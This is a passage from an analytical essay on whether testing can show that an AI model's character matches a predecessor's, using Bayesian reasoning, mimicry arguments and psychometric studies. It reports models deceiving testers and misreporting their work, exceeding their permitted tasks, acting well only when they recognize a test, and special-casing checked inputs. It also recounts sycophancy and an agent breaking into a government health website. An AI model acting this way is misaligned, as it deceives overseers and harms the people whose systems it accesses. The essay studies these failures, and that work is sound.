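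0.10 / (0.60 + 0.30 × 0.0066 + 0.10) = 0.10 / 0.702 ≈ 14%

For two people, it is 0.01 / 0.811, or about 1.2%. The table shows how the probabilities change as the tests accumulate.

| Clean tests | Two people: same / visible / hidden | Two models: same / visible / hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% / 19% / 1% | 60% / 30% / 10% |
| 100 | 91.0% / 7.9% / 1.1% | 74.1% / 13.6% / 12.3% |
| 500 | 98.6% / 0.2% / 1.2% | 85.5% / 0.3% / 14.2% |
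| Any larger number, at the limit | 98.8% / 0% / 1.2% | 85.7% / 0% / 14.3% |

The tests nearly rule out visible differences, which greatly reduces the chance that the models differ at all, from 40% to under 15%. But the ratio of "hidden" to "same" stays at 1 to 6 for the models and 1 to 80 for the people. The probability of a hidden difference between the models even rises, from 10% to 14%, because the probability previously assigned to visible differences is now split between "hidden" and "same".

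After 500 tests, more of the same kind are nearly useless, but a new kind of test would help more. Suppose half of the hidden differences would show up 1% of the time in the new test. Another 500 clean results, all from that test, would lower the probability of a hidden difference between the models from 14% to just under 8%. The subject-object questions were a new kind of test for BERT, and they did reveal differences.

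### Whether the priors are fair

The objector will notice that the tests treat people and models the same way. The whole gap between 1.2% and 14% comes from the priors, which were assumed without evidence. Someone who already believes that models are more likely than people to have hidden differences will get that belief back from the calculation, slightly enlarged.

The objector can also offer different numbers. Perhaps 1% is too low for people, since embezzlers often behave impeccably for years. With priors of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, the probability of a hidden difference between two people after 500 clean tests is 5.9%. And perhaps 10% is too high for two models that share a base and most of their training data and differ in one round of fine-tuning. With priors of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, the probability for the models is 1.1%. On these figures, trusting the successor model is less risky than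 trusting the new bookkeeper.

I don't think the evidence settles which set of numbers is closer to the truth, and there may be no single answer. A successor fine-tuned from the old base should get a higher prior for "same" than one with a new base and new training methods. The prior should also depend on the trait. *Strangers to Themselves* gives some reason to expect two models to lie in similar situations, but very little reason to expect them to follow an airline's rules in similar situations.

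The best way to find a prior would be to count how many of the successors that passed a developer's comparison tests later turned out to differ from the old model in some important way. But there haven't been many successors, whereas employers have millions of past employees to learn from. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, ten successors with no such differences would show only that the rate is probably below 26%. Even that assumes the next successor resembles the last ten, which is doubtful if the developer has changed how it trains them. This shortage of past cases is a better argument for caution about models than anything in the five steps of the untestability argument, though it will weaken as the record grows.

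### A successor that failed its tests

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, over safety concerns raised by its own tests. The model had been due for release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that it showed more deceptive behavior than its predecessor and in some tests didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to perform, without checking back. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that it did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, didn't name.

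NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that Jain said the new model had improved on "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task gets hard. This improvement may be related to the model's faults, since a model that doesn't give up easily might also be slower to stop when it reaches the limits of its authority. A business owner could have the same experience with a new bookkeeper who works much harder than the old one but pays invoices without approval and is vague about it afterwards.

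OpenAI presumably wanted both models to report their work honestly, so the case shows how little a shared description of character guarantees. The name "6.1" doesn't show whether the two models have the same base. But one case can't supply a prior, especially since successors that fail their tests make the news more often than those that pass.

In the calculation, GPT-6.1 Astra had a visible difference, and the tests detected it, which was enough to rule out that the models were the same. So an objector who says that we learn a good deal about models from tests is right, and OpenAI acted on what it learned. A defender of the untestability argument can agree, because the argument is about what follows when the tests detect no difference.

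Tests of the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, show how hard that is to judge. Two tests of what sounds like the same trait, staying within authorized limits, ranked it and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in opposite orders. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published when the model was released, described a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorized attacks in a simulation.

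The results don't contradict each other, because the tests put the models in different situations. "Stays within its authority" may be too broad a description of what either test measured, much as "honest" was too broad for Hartshorne and May's schoolchildren. Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests, and the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) now includes the warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

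OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. In company results reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), the model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. A customer can't learn much from those results about whether the model reports its work honestly. The faults of GPT-6.1 Astra are more relevant, but how relevant depends on what OpenAI changed between 6.1 and 6.2.

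## Ask whether the behavior was trained to look right

When a model fails an honesty test, the result is easier to believe than when it passes, because developers train their models to look honest. Nobody trained GPT-6.1 Astra to look deceptive, so OpenAI had little reason to doubt the tests in which it did. A pass is harder to interpret because the human raters who score a model's answers during training can only score what they notice. If a false answer sounds true to them, training favors it as much as a true one. One known result is sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, which became notorious after OpenAI updated GPT-4o in 2025.

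A model trained this way could still be perfectly honest, but its good behavior is weaker evidence of honesty than the same behavior would be without that training. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much weaker the evidence can get.

Suppose that an honest assistant gives honest-looking answers 95% of the time and a dishonest one gives them 50% of the time. By Bayes' theorem, each honest-looking answer multiplies the odds that the assistant is honest by 0.95/0.50, or 1.9. Twenty independent ones multiply the odds by about 376,000. Now suppose that training raises the dishonest assistant's rate to 94%. Each honest-looking answer then multiplies the odds by only about 1.01. Twenty multiply them by about 1.24, even though the tester reads the same answers in both cases.

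### Butterflies and chatbots

The philosophers Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, explain when a resemblance weakens an inference like this. Their example from biology is the viceroy butterfly, which evolved to look like the toxic monarch butterfly, so that predators avoid it. Biologists call the monarch the "model", but "original" is less confusing in a discussion of language models. Mimicry then involves:

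- an original, which has an observable signal S1 (the monarch's wing pattern) and a further feature F that the signal normally indicates (toxicity);
- a receiver, which treats S1 as a sign of F (the predator);
- a mimic, which has a similar signal S2 because of how receivers react to the resemblance (the viceroy).

Whether something is a mimic depends on why it has the signal. The viceroy butterfly has its wing pattern because predators avoid monarchs. That explanation doesn't depend on whether the viceroy is toxic, and it might be toxic to some predators. Mimicry also doesn't have to fool the receiver. A parrot mimics speech, but its owner knows it isn't a person. Imitation alone isn't mimicry, because it isn't always done for an audience. For example, someone might cross a stream on the same stones as you just to keep their feet dry.

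A toy that says "hello" when a child switches it on is a mimic in this sense. Among people, the word normally indicates an intention to greet someone, which the toy lacks. Schwitzgebel and Pober think that language models have the same structure. A model's first training scores its output only on how well it matches human text. Different texts would change the model's answers even if the world stayed the same. In later training, rewards for humanlike answers strengthen the mimicry, while rewards for correct answers or completed tasks make the model less of a pure mimic.

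Their argument about consciousness goes like this:

1. When something is a mimic, its signal is not normally enough to infer the feature that the signal indicates in the original.
2. An important range of AI systems mimic the signs of consciousness.
3. Therefore, we can't infer that these systems are conscious from signs that would normally indicate consciousness in people.

This leaves open whether the systems are conscious, but anyone who thinks they are needs a separate argument, or a reason to think that nothing could produce those signs without being conscious. An earlier version, Schwitzgebel's *How the Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness Works* (2024), adds that any such argument will be highly contentious for the foreseeable future.

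Schwitzgebel and Pober use the argument against a parity principle of their own, that we should apply the same tests for consciousness to robots and to aliens. If an alien steps out of a spaceship and greets you, they think you should assume that it is conscious. Otherwise humans would be suspiciously lucky to be conscious when so many equally sophisticated species (they assume at least a thousand in the observable universe) were not. But if a robot that engineers designed to act human greets you in the same way, they think you should withhold judgment, because its behavior has a different explanation. A defender of the untestability argument can likewise argue that when a bookkeeper and a model pass the same test, their behavior has different explanations.

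### Whether the argument carries over to character

Consciousness may be something more than behavior, and experts disagree about what it depends on. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, built a probability model that gives more weight to evidence about a system's detailed organization than to evidence from its surface behavior. Their illustrative probabilities that current language models are conscious range from below 1% to about 80%, depending on the model's assumptions.

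Character, as a set of dispositions, is much closer to behavior. Suppose a model would tell the truth in every situation, including those where lying would benefit it and nobody would find out. It's hard to see what someone could mean by adding that it merely imitates honesty. Similarly, a butterfly that copied the monarch so thoroughly that it poisoned every predator would be toxic. Someone might mean that real honesty requires the right motive, but a bank customer who wants a correct answer needn't care about the motive.

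For character, then, the signal is how the model behaves where evaluators can see and judge it, and the hidden feature has to be how it behaves elsewhere. This gap is smaller than the one between speech and consciousness, and testers can narrow it by checking more. For example, giving raters a customer's account records lets them check whether the model gave the right balance, rather than only whether it sounded confident.

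A mimic may also need to have the real trait to convince a demanding receiver. Schwitzgebel and Pober point out that the obvious way to act reliably as if you have a long-term memory is to have one. Similarly, a model whose raters check every figure may have no easier way to look accurate than to be accurate. Training that makes dishonest assistants look honest may also make some of them honest. The earlier calculation left out this effect, which raises the prior probability of honesty even though the training weakens the later evidence. So a tester needs to know both whether raters were used and how good they were.

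It would also be a mistake to treat behavior as no evidence at all. In *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, Rushing (2024) examines a rule that some critics of AI testing seem to follow, which is that behavior is evidence of a mental ability only if there is a theoretical reason to expect that ability. The reason might be a special feature of the system, such as a connection between its words and the things they refer to. Rushing argues that, in terms of probability, the rule makes failing a test evidence that the system has the feature.

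To see how that can happen, suppose, again with invented numbers, that a system has a 50% chance of having the feature. A system with the feature has a 40% chance of having the ability, and a system without it has none, so the overall probability of the ability is 20%. Now the system passes a test, which would raise the 40% to 80%. For the overall probability to stay at 20%, the probability of the feature has to fall from 50% to 25%. Passing would then be evidence against the feature that is supposed to produce good performance, and failing would be evidence for it. According to Rushing, saying that behavior provides only very weak evidence leads to a similar problem.

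Rushing writes about abilities and sets aside models that recognize tests. Still, the argument is useful against the claim that mimicry makes a successor's test results worthless. In the opening example, twenty answers from the assistant trained to look honest raised the odds, though only slightly.

### How models describe themselves

If training can produce the signs of a trait without the trait itself, this may well happen in a model's descriptions of itself. Any model can easily write "I am careful", and a rater can't tell whether that's true just by reading it. Several recent studies compare such descriptions with behavior.

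In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 instruction-tuned models, which are fine-tuned to act as assistants, one questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and another on self-regulation. The models also did five tasks based on experiments with people. In the first, they decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, with rewards for good cards and penalties for bad ones. In the second, which measured stereotyping, they matched words to social groups. Two honesty tasks tested whether a model's confidence in an answer fitted its accuracy, and whether it gave the same confidence on review. The last task measured sycophancy by whether a model changed its answer to a moral dilemma when a user disagreed.

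If the questionnaires worked for models as they do for people, a model that scores higher on self-regulation, for example, should stereotype less. Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction found in people, close to the 50% expected by chance.

Some larger models did better. Across all links, including those that weren't statistically significant, the direction matched the human one 64% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for the largest Qwen model, compared with 43% to 50% for the smaller Llama and Qwen models. Only the 82% result was clearly better than chance. When Han and colleagues instructed the models to be agreeable, the models' questionnaire answers became much more agreeable, but there was little consistent change in how often they gave in to the user.

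But the comparison with people may be too harsh. Broad traits don't predict single acts well in people either, as Mischel found, and the correlation for the Big Five rarely exceeds about 0.20. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by most of the same team, took up this problem with 11 models and added questions about the task itself, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in this particular game. When the questions and the task came in the same conversation, answers to these questions correlated with behavior at 0.40 on average across the card game, sycophancy and honesty. In people, stated intentions correlate with behavior at about 0.47. The models' Big Five scores still predicted practically nothing, with correlations of at most 0.07.

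This link may not mean that we can learn about a model by asking it. Within one conversation, the model's earlier answers are part of its input, so it may just be staying consistent with what it has already written. When the questions and the task came in separate conversations, the link disappeared for sycophancy but remained for stereotyping and honesty. The link for stereotyping was also reversed in the shared conversations, where the more strongly a model's answers expressed an intention to avoid bias, the more stereotyped its choices were (−0.59). Kocielnik and colleagues expected this because people who try hard to suppress a bias can show a similar reversal.

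Perhaps the questions were the problem, because psychologists wrote most of them for people. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) tested this with 300 new questions about things models do, such as adding needless warnings or refusing harmless requests. The answers were very consistent and fell into five traits. Contreras then collected 2,500 responses to ordinary requests. Three AI judges rated all of them on the same traits, and 151 people rated a sample.

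The models' self-descriptions correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09 on average. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded. Wordiness was a partial exception, at 0.40. For a trait that amounts to being a good assistant, the self-descriptions correlated much more strongly with the AI judges' ratings (0.53) than with the human ratings (0.18). The sample is small, but a developer who checked only with AI judges could easily conclude that the models' self-descriptions were accurate.

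Models' predictions about themselves also seem too favorable. *Strangers to Themselves* reports that models predict less harmful behavior when asked about "you" than when asked about capable AI agents in general. Their answers about agents in general predict their own behavior just as well as their answers about themselves. Job applicants also describe themselves too favorably, and an owner who hired a bookkeeper on the basis of a questionnaire would be partly to blame if the bookkeeper behaved badly.

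So far this is evidence against asking models about their character, not against watching what they do. In Contreras's study, human and AI ratings of the models' behavior correlated at 0.51. The models differed in ways that observers could see, as the objector's argument requires.

### Tests written for people

A questionnaire that works for people may measure something else in a model, or nothing. In their paper *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) urge researchers to stop evaluating AI with human tests. They compare the practice to attaching a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero wouldn't mean that the robot is dead.

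Psychologists have a condition for using one test on two groups, which they call measurement invariance. In a simple version, a person's answer to question i is

X_i = α_i + λ_i × ξ + ε_i

Here ξ is the person's true level of the trait, such as honesty. The number λ_i is how strongly the answer depends on the trait, α_i is a baseline, and ε_i is noise. Measurement invariance requires people with the same level of the trait to have the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to:

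F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

People with the same level of a trait can answer a question differently if they belong to different groups. For example, a questionnaire on honesty might include "I have never taken supplies home from the office." People who have never worked in an office will agree, however dishonest they are, so an equal score doesn't mean they are as honest as people who have.

Models can also get a human-looking score without having the trait. Questionnaires usually reverse some questions, so that agreeing with "I am quiet" lowers the score for extraversion. A model that answers 4 out of 5 to everything gets a 4 on ordinary questions and a 2 on reversed ones, so its average is 3 if half the questions are reversed. In one reference sample, the human averages for the Big Five traits were between 2.89 and 3.66, so this model would look like a fairly typical person.

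Sühr and colleagues add that we can't assume invariance even between two models, because developers fine-tune them to different degrees on different data. For a successor, this matters more than the comparison with people. Suppose a developer trained the successor, but not the old model, on practice questions that resemble the developer's honesty test. The two models could then get the same score but differ considerably in honesty.

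The objector can fairly reply that human tests have this problem too. A university entrance exam would be a poor way to compare six-year-olds, and psychologists check whether a test measures the same trait in different groups of people because sometimes it doesn't. A tester can also avoid much of the problem by recording behavior instead of trying to measure a trait. If a model gave 3,000 bank customers the right balance, that is a fact about its behavior whether or not "honesty" means the same thing in models and people. The problem returns when someone uses the result to predict what the model will do in a different kind of situation.

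### When a model recognizes a test

A bookkeeper who knows that the auditor comes on Tuesday might be careful only on Tuesdays. Similarly, a model with evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognizes when it is being tested, might behave well only in tests. The cue it uses to recognize a test just has to be common in tests and rare in ordinary use, like the guardrails in Santos-Grueiro's grid.

The effect on test results depends on how often the model recognizes a test and on whether it then behaves differently. Suppose it recognizes a fraction a of the tests and never lies in those, but lies with probability p in the rest. It will then lie in a fraction (1 − a) × p of all the tests. By the rule of three, n clean tests put an upper bound of about 3/n on that product, so the bound on p itself is

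3 / (n × (1 − a))

With 3,000 clean tests, the upper bound on how often the model lies rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200 if it recognizes 80% of the tests as tests, and to 1 in 10 if it recognizes 99%. If it recognizes 99.9%, only about three tests remain, which is too few to give a useful bound.

This assumes the worst about how the model responds when it recognizes a test. A model could recognize every test and behave no differently, just as many bookkeepers do the same work on Tuesdays as on other days. So a high recognition rate isn't evidence of bad behavior, but it does mean a tester can conclude less from good behavior. A model may also mistake real conversations for tests, which helps the user. If it does this in half of its real conversations and behaves well in those, it lies only half as often in use as p would suggest.

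Tests can affect behavior even without this kind of recognition. Kocielnik and colleagues found that a model asked to evaluate a way of acting tended to adopt it without being told to. Sycophancy in one conversation didn't carry over to another. A tester who questioned the model before watching it would have partly measured the effect of the questions.

### People manage impressions too

The objector can reply that people also behave in ways meant to impress whoever is judging them. Applicants rehearse for interviews and present their faults as strengths. New employees behave well until their probation period ends. If such behavior is poor evidence of character, then much of what we believe about our colleagues also rests on poor evidence.

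This seems right for interviews, since people are bad at detecting strangers' lies. An owner who relied only on the interview would know about as little as a tester who relied on a model's description of itself.

A year of clean accounts is different, because a dishonest bookkeeper has to give up money to fake it. Suppose they could safely steal $500 a month. A year of good behavior costs them $6,000, which is worth giving up only if they expect to steal more than that later. Many thieves won't wait that long, so a clean year rules them out. However many test questions a model answers well, it gives up nothing comparable, as far as anyone can tell, because training has already made good answers likely.

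The length of the test also affects people more than models. Someone who is pretending has to remember to pretend even when tired, ill or drunk, while a model's parameters do not change during the test.

A bookkeeper on probation knows when it ends, but a model without a memory of past conversations has to work out afresh each time whether it is being tested. If it fails to recognize 1% of the tests and lies in all of those, 3,000 tests should contain about 30 lies. A long run of tests without lies is therefore evidence that a model isn't putting on an act, unless such a model would almost always recognize a test or would rarely lie when it didn't. The tests have to vary, though, because a model that recognizes one will probably recognize others with the same layout.

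Another question is whether the judge's approval produced the behavior in the first place. Approval shapes people too. Parents praise children for telling the truth and punish them for lying, and plenty of adult honesty must have started that way, so approval in someone's past can't by itself make their honesty a sham. Schwitzgebel and Pober do see a difference between models and children who are learning to talk. A child who repeats the word "blicket" while looking at a blicket has understood what the word refers to, and this understanding explains what the child says. The contrast is good for language but less clear for honesty, because a child may well hand in a lost toy for the praise.

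A more important difference is that the owner didn't raise the new bookkeeper, so he has a separate chance to notice what her parents missed. A developer often trains and tests the same model, sometimes using similar raters with similar instructions. If these raters can't spot a certain kind of false answer, training may make it more common, and raters will then miss it in testing for the same reason. Outside testers with different methods would be more like the owner. Developers could fix much of this problem, because it comes from how they organize their testing and not from what models are.

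### Tests designed for models

The practical answer is to look for situations in which a model could look right without being right. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, argue that most tests of AI agents record only whether the agent succeeded, although very different behavior can lead to the same success. One negotiator may get a discount by finding out what the other side cares about and another by making threats, and a client who sees only the discount can't tell which method was used.

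If two agents get the same score on a test but differ in the property we care about, such as honesty, then the score doesn't identify that property. A better test adds a measurement on which they differ. In one of the paper's examples, two programming agents both fix a bug well enough to pass every automated check. One has found the cause, while the other has written special cases for the inputs being checked. Reading their changes to the code shows the difference at once.

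Another method is to change one detail of the situation and see whether the behavior changes too. If a shopping assistant's recommendations change with star ratings the customer doesn't care about, it isn't finding what the customer wants. To test whether the successor is honest, the bank could ask it the same question about a lost payment twice, once when the customer has a statement that would expose a lie and once when the customer doesn't. An honest model should give the same account both times. An owner can rarely run this test on a bookkeeper, who would remember the first version.

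Cherep and colleagues also want developers to use what such tests reveal to train the model, and then test it again. This may well improve the model, but it also trains the model to satisfy the test, so good results on that test are weaker evidence than before. Cherep and colleagues propose retesting on data kept out of the training. A developer comparing a successor with an old model would therefore need to keep some tests out of the training of both, and write new ones when the old ones end up in it.

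## Compare the feedback that people and models receive

People keep noticing what their colleagues do after tests and probation periods end. If a new bookkeeper is less honest than she seemed, someone will probably find out, and she knows it. A defender of the untestability argument can therefore say that people can reasonably trust each other on limited evidence, because later feedback will expose or correct many of their mistakes. Models also get plenty of feedback, but most of it reaches them in a different way.

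Social feedback can reveal someone's character and also form it. When a former employer tells the owner that the bookkeeper once borrowed from the till, the owner learns more about her, but her character stays the same. When the former employer makes her pay the money back and she never does it again, she has changed, even if the owner never hears about it.

### Reputation and the choice of partners

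Nobody sees an acquaintance in every kind of situation, but people compare notes. One friend has lent her money, another has shared a flat with her, and a third has seen her lose at cards. Together they know more than one friend who had watched her at work for three times as long. (Gossip is less useful when all three are repeating the same rumor.)

People also give bad news about someone's morals more weight than good news. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is hallucination really why AI cannot be trusted?*, cites research in which one betrayal counted heavily against a long record of honesty. When people judged ability, successes counted for more than failures, and a single failure did little harm.

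This asymmetry makes sense as a matter of probability. Suppose that a basically honest bookkeeper steals on one day in 10,000 and a dishonest one on one day in 100. A theft multiplies the odds that a bookkeeper is dishonest by 100. A clean day multiplies the odds that she is honest by only 0.9999/0.99, or about 1.01, so it takes about 460 clean days to cancel out one theft. With ability, successes are more informative than failures, because a weak chess player almost never beats a grandmaster, while strong players often lose.

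A bad reputation is harmful because people can choose whom they deal with. Nicolas Baumard, Jean-Baptiste André and Dan Sperber based a theory of fairness on this in *A Mutualistic Approach to Morality* (2013). Someone who takes too much of the joint earnings loses partners to fairer competitors, and someone who accepts too little gets less than they could elsewhere. People who divide things fairly therefore do best, and over many generations this could favor those who care about fairness for its own sake. Pretending to care is risky because a pretender has to judge each time whether anyone will find out, and one mistake can ruin a reputation that took years to build.

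If this theory is right, reputation has helped to form human character as well as reveal it. The theory explains why many people care about fairness, but the owner can't tell from it whether this bookkeeper does. It also depends on people learning about unfairness in time to choose someone else.

### Becoming someone others can predict

When we describe people as having intentions, beliefs and traits, we also push them to live up to the description. This is called mindshaping, and Tadeusz Zawidzki (2013), in *Mindshaping*, puts it at the center of human social life. He and Victoria McGeer think that the usual view of how people understand each other leaves out much of what happens. That view describes what philosophers call mindreading, in which we work out what someone already believes and wants, then predict what they will do.

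Suppose the bookkeeper says that she intends to close the accounts by Friday. Her colleagues plan around it, and if the accounts are still open on Monday, someone asks why. "The bank was late" is an acceptable answer, but "I just felt like saying Friday" isn't. People have treated her like this since childhood, so she has learned to announce an intention only when she has one and then to carry it out, which is partly why her colleagues can predict what she will do.

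According to Cognition and Culture's *Could mindshaping be the bedrock of human social cognition?*, Zawidzki thinks that without this shaping, the minds of people in a group could diverge in indefinitely many ways. Mindshaping makes their minds more alike, so mindreading becomes manageable. This gives the defender a second reason, besides common ancestry, to expect human differences to stay within a familiar range. A child with habits as odd as stealing only when the third invoice is for $417 would have to explain many of them to puzzled adults, and would probably drop most of them. But others can only question what they see, so mindshaping protects less against secret faults.

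The twin studies needn't count against this view. They suggest that growing up in the same home matters little, but mindshaping could work mainly by giving everyone in a society the same habits.

In *Enculturating folk-psychologists*, McGeer adds that adults continue to need this social support. If so, the owner's prediction depends partly on the people around the bookkeeper, who would ask questions if she started behaving strangely. The prediction might fail if she moved to a job where nobody asked. But an objector can also argue from this point that if colleagues and auditors count as part of what makes a person trustworthy, the people who monitor a model should count as well.

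Training a model toward a written character resembles mindshaping, because the developer first describes the model as honest and then adjusts it to fit that description. Users can also influence a model by telling it what it is like, but that influence may end with the conversation, as the models' stated intentions about sycophancy did in the study by Kocielnik and colleagues. By contrast, a colleague can remind the bookkeeper next month of what she said about herself today.

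### A game with and without punishment

In a well-known experiment on feedback, *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter had 240 students play a game in groups of four. In each round, every player received 20 money units and decided how many to put into a shared project. Each unit in the project paid 0.4 units to every member of the group, including the person who had contributed it. A player who contributed g units to a total of G therefore earned

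20 − g + 0.4 × G

A player who contributes one unit loses 0.6 overall but earns the group 1.6. Each player therefore does best by contributing nothing, even though the group does best if everyone contributes everything.

In some rounds, players could see what the others had contributed and then pay to punish them. Each unit a player spent took three from the person punished. The table shows how this can affect someone who contributes nothing.

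| Situation | Earnings |
|---|---|
| All four contribute 20 | 32 each |
| Nobody contributes | 20 each |
| Three contribute 20 and one contributes nothing | 24 for each contributor, 44 for the other player |
| The same, and each contributor spends 2 units on punishing the other player | 22 for each contributor, 26 for the other player |

Contributing nothing earned a player 12 units more than joining in if nobody punished it, but 6 units less if all three contributors did. Punishing cost each contributor 2 units, and they couldn't expect to get anything back because nobody met the same player twice. Even so, more than four in five players punished someone at least once. More than three-quarters of the players contributed at least 15 of their 20 units in the last round with punishment, while more than half contributed nothing in the last round without it.

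This shows that feedback can change what people do, but it may not change their character. In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon tells the story of Gyges, a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. Glaucon suggests that anyone with such a ring would behave as badly as Gyges, and that people act justly only because others are watching.

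The contributors in the experiment look a lot like Glaucon's people. Half of the players had the rounds with punishment first, and their contributions fell as soon as they could no longer punish each other. Six rounds with punishment hadn't taught them to keep contributing as much without it. The players who punished others are harder for Glaucon to explain, because they gave up money to enforce a standard on strangers, with no reputation to gain. They seem to have brought that disposition with them, perhaps from years of the kind of feedback that McGeer and Zawidzki describe. A laboratory session of an hour or two is too short to show how such a disposition forms.

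Good behavior under observation may be enough for the owner as long as the observation continues, but it isn't enough when the safe is open and nobody else is in the building.

### Where a model's feedback goes

A model gets feedback during training, when each score changes its parameters, and the developer gets more from testers before release. After release, users complain, rate answers with a thumbs up or down, or switch to another product, but the deployed model's parameters usually stay the same. If it misleads one customer about a lost payment and she complains, it is just as likely to mislead the next customer. Her complaint can change its behavior only if the developer rewrites its instructions or trains a new version, whereas a bookkeeper can learn from a complaint the same afternoon.

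Some products store information about a user between conversations, but this doesn't always correct the model's faults. OpenAI has found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes makes the model more sycophantic.

The consequences of a model's faults also fall on someone else. A dishonest bookkeeper may lose her job and her friends, but when a model misbehaves, its developer apologizes, loses customers or goes to court. *Is hallucination really why AI cannot be trusted?* treats this as the crucial difference and hypothesizes that we trust people because groups automatically detect and punish bad behavior, driven by painful feelings such as guilt and the fear of exclusion. On this view, an AI system has nothing to lose and feels none of this, so when its trained behavior breaks down, nothing inside it counteracts the failure. Training can't supply this mechanism, because much of it works through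 a sense of unease that nobody has put into words.

The essay grants that we trust bridges, which feel no pain either. We trust them because engineers inspect them and repair the cracks. The parity objection depends on whether someone finds and corrects the faults, and a developer can do that without the model feeling anything. A developer who might lose customers also has a reason to do it. Training doesn't depend only on written rules, either. A rater who dislikes an answer without knowing why can still give it a low score, so some of that unease affects the training. But feedback that goes through a developer can fail, because the developer may miss the fault, misinterpret it or not act on it.

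### An update that users liked

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that most people were then using in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about a day.

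OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so training favored the kinds of answer that users had rated well. In its early assessment, OpenAI thinks that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

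User reactions also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI had given it to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The update also did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, which is the kind of vague unease the essay describes. OpenAI noticed this but gave more weight to the positive results, a decision it later called wrong.

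User feedback helped to cause the fault and to get it past the final check, but after the release it was also among the signals that showed OpenAI its mistake.

The users who tried the new version were choosing between two assistants, as people choose between partners in Baumard, André and Sperber's theory, and their choice favored the wrong trait, flattery. A rating given right after an answer reflects how the answer feels, because the user has not yet acted on it by, say, quitting a job or sending an angry letter. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

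People reward flattery too, and many flatterers have done well at work. But a friend who praises your dull novel will still be around when publishers reject it, and you may trust her praise less next time. A model's training includes that kind of later feedback only if someone goes back and asks the user how things turned out.

People discovered this fault within three days, partly because users could see it in their own conversations. OpenAI could then restore the old version almost immediately, whereas an employer can't restore a bookkeeper to how they were before they picked up a bad habit.

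### A break-in that nobody noticed

A year later, a much more serious fault took much longer to find. In June 2026 OpenAI had an internal test model, which lacked the safeguards of its public products, look up how much the Australian government spends per person on skin medicines in the state of Victoria. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, reports that the model couldn't find the figures, so it broke into a statistics website for Medicare, the national health insurance program. OpenAI found no sign that the model had seen any patient's records, but the model did open files that weren't public.

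Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the website | 0 |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
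| September 11 | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirm the weakness in the website | 88 |

OpenAI found the break-in only because its agents had attacked another company, Hugging Face, in July, which led it to review billions of old training and test runs. The Australian government hadn't noticed the break-in, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the official investigation would also examine why. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the break-in might have gone undiscovered if the company hadn't reported it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

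The facts weren't entirely clear even after OpenAI had looked into them. OpenAI said in a September email that it had found no evidence of the model accessing credentials, but Stanciuc later reported that the model had taken login credentials.

People annoyed by the flattering update could complain about it, but the break-in made no user unhappy. Feedback during training could even make this kind of fault worse. If a grader checks only the final figure, an agent that breaks into a website to get it scores as well as one that finds it in a published report.

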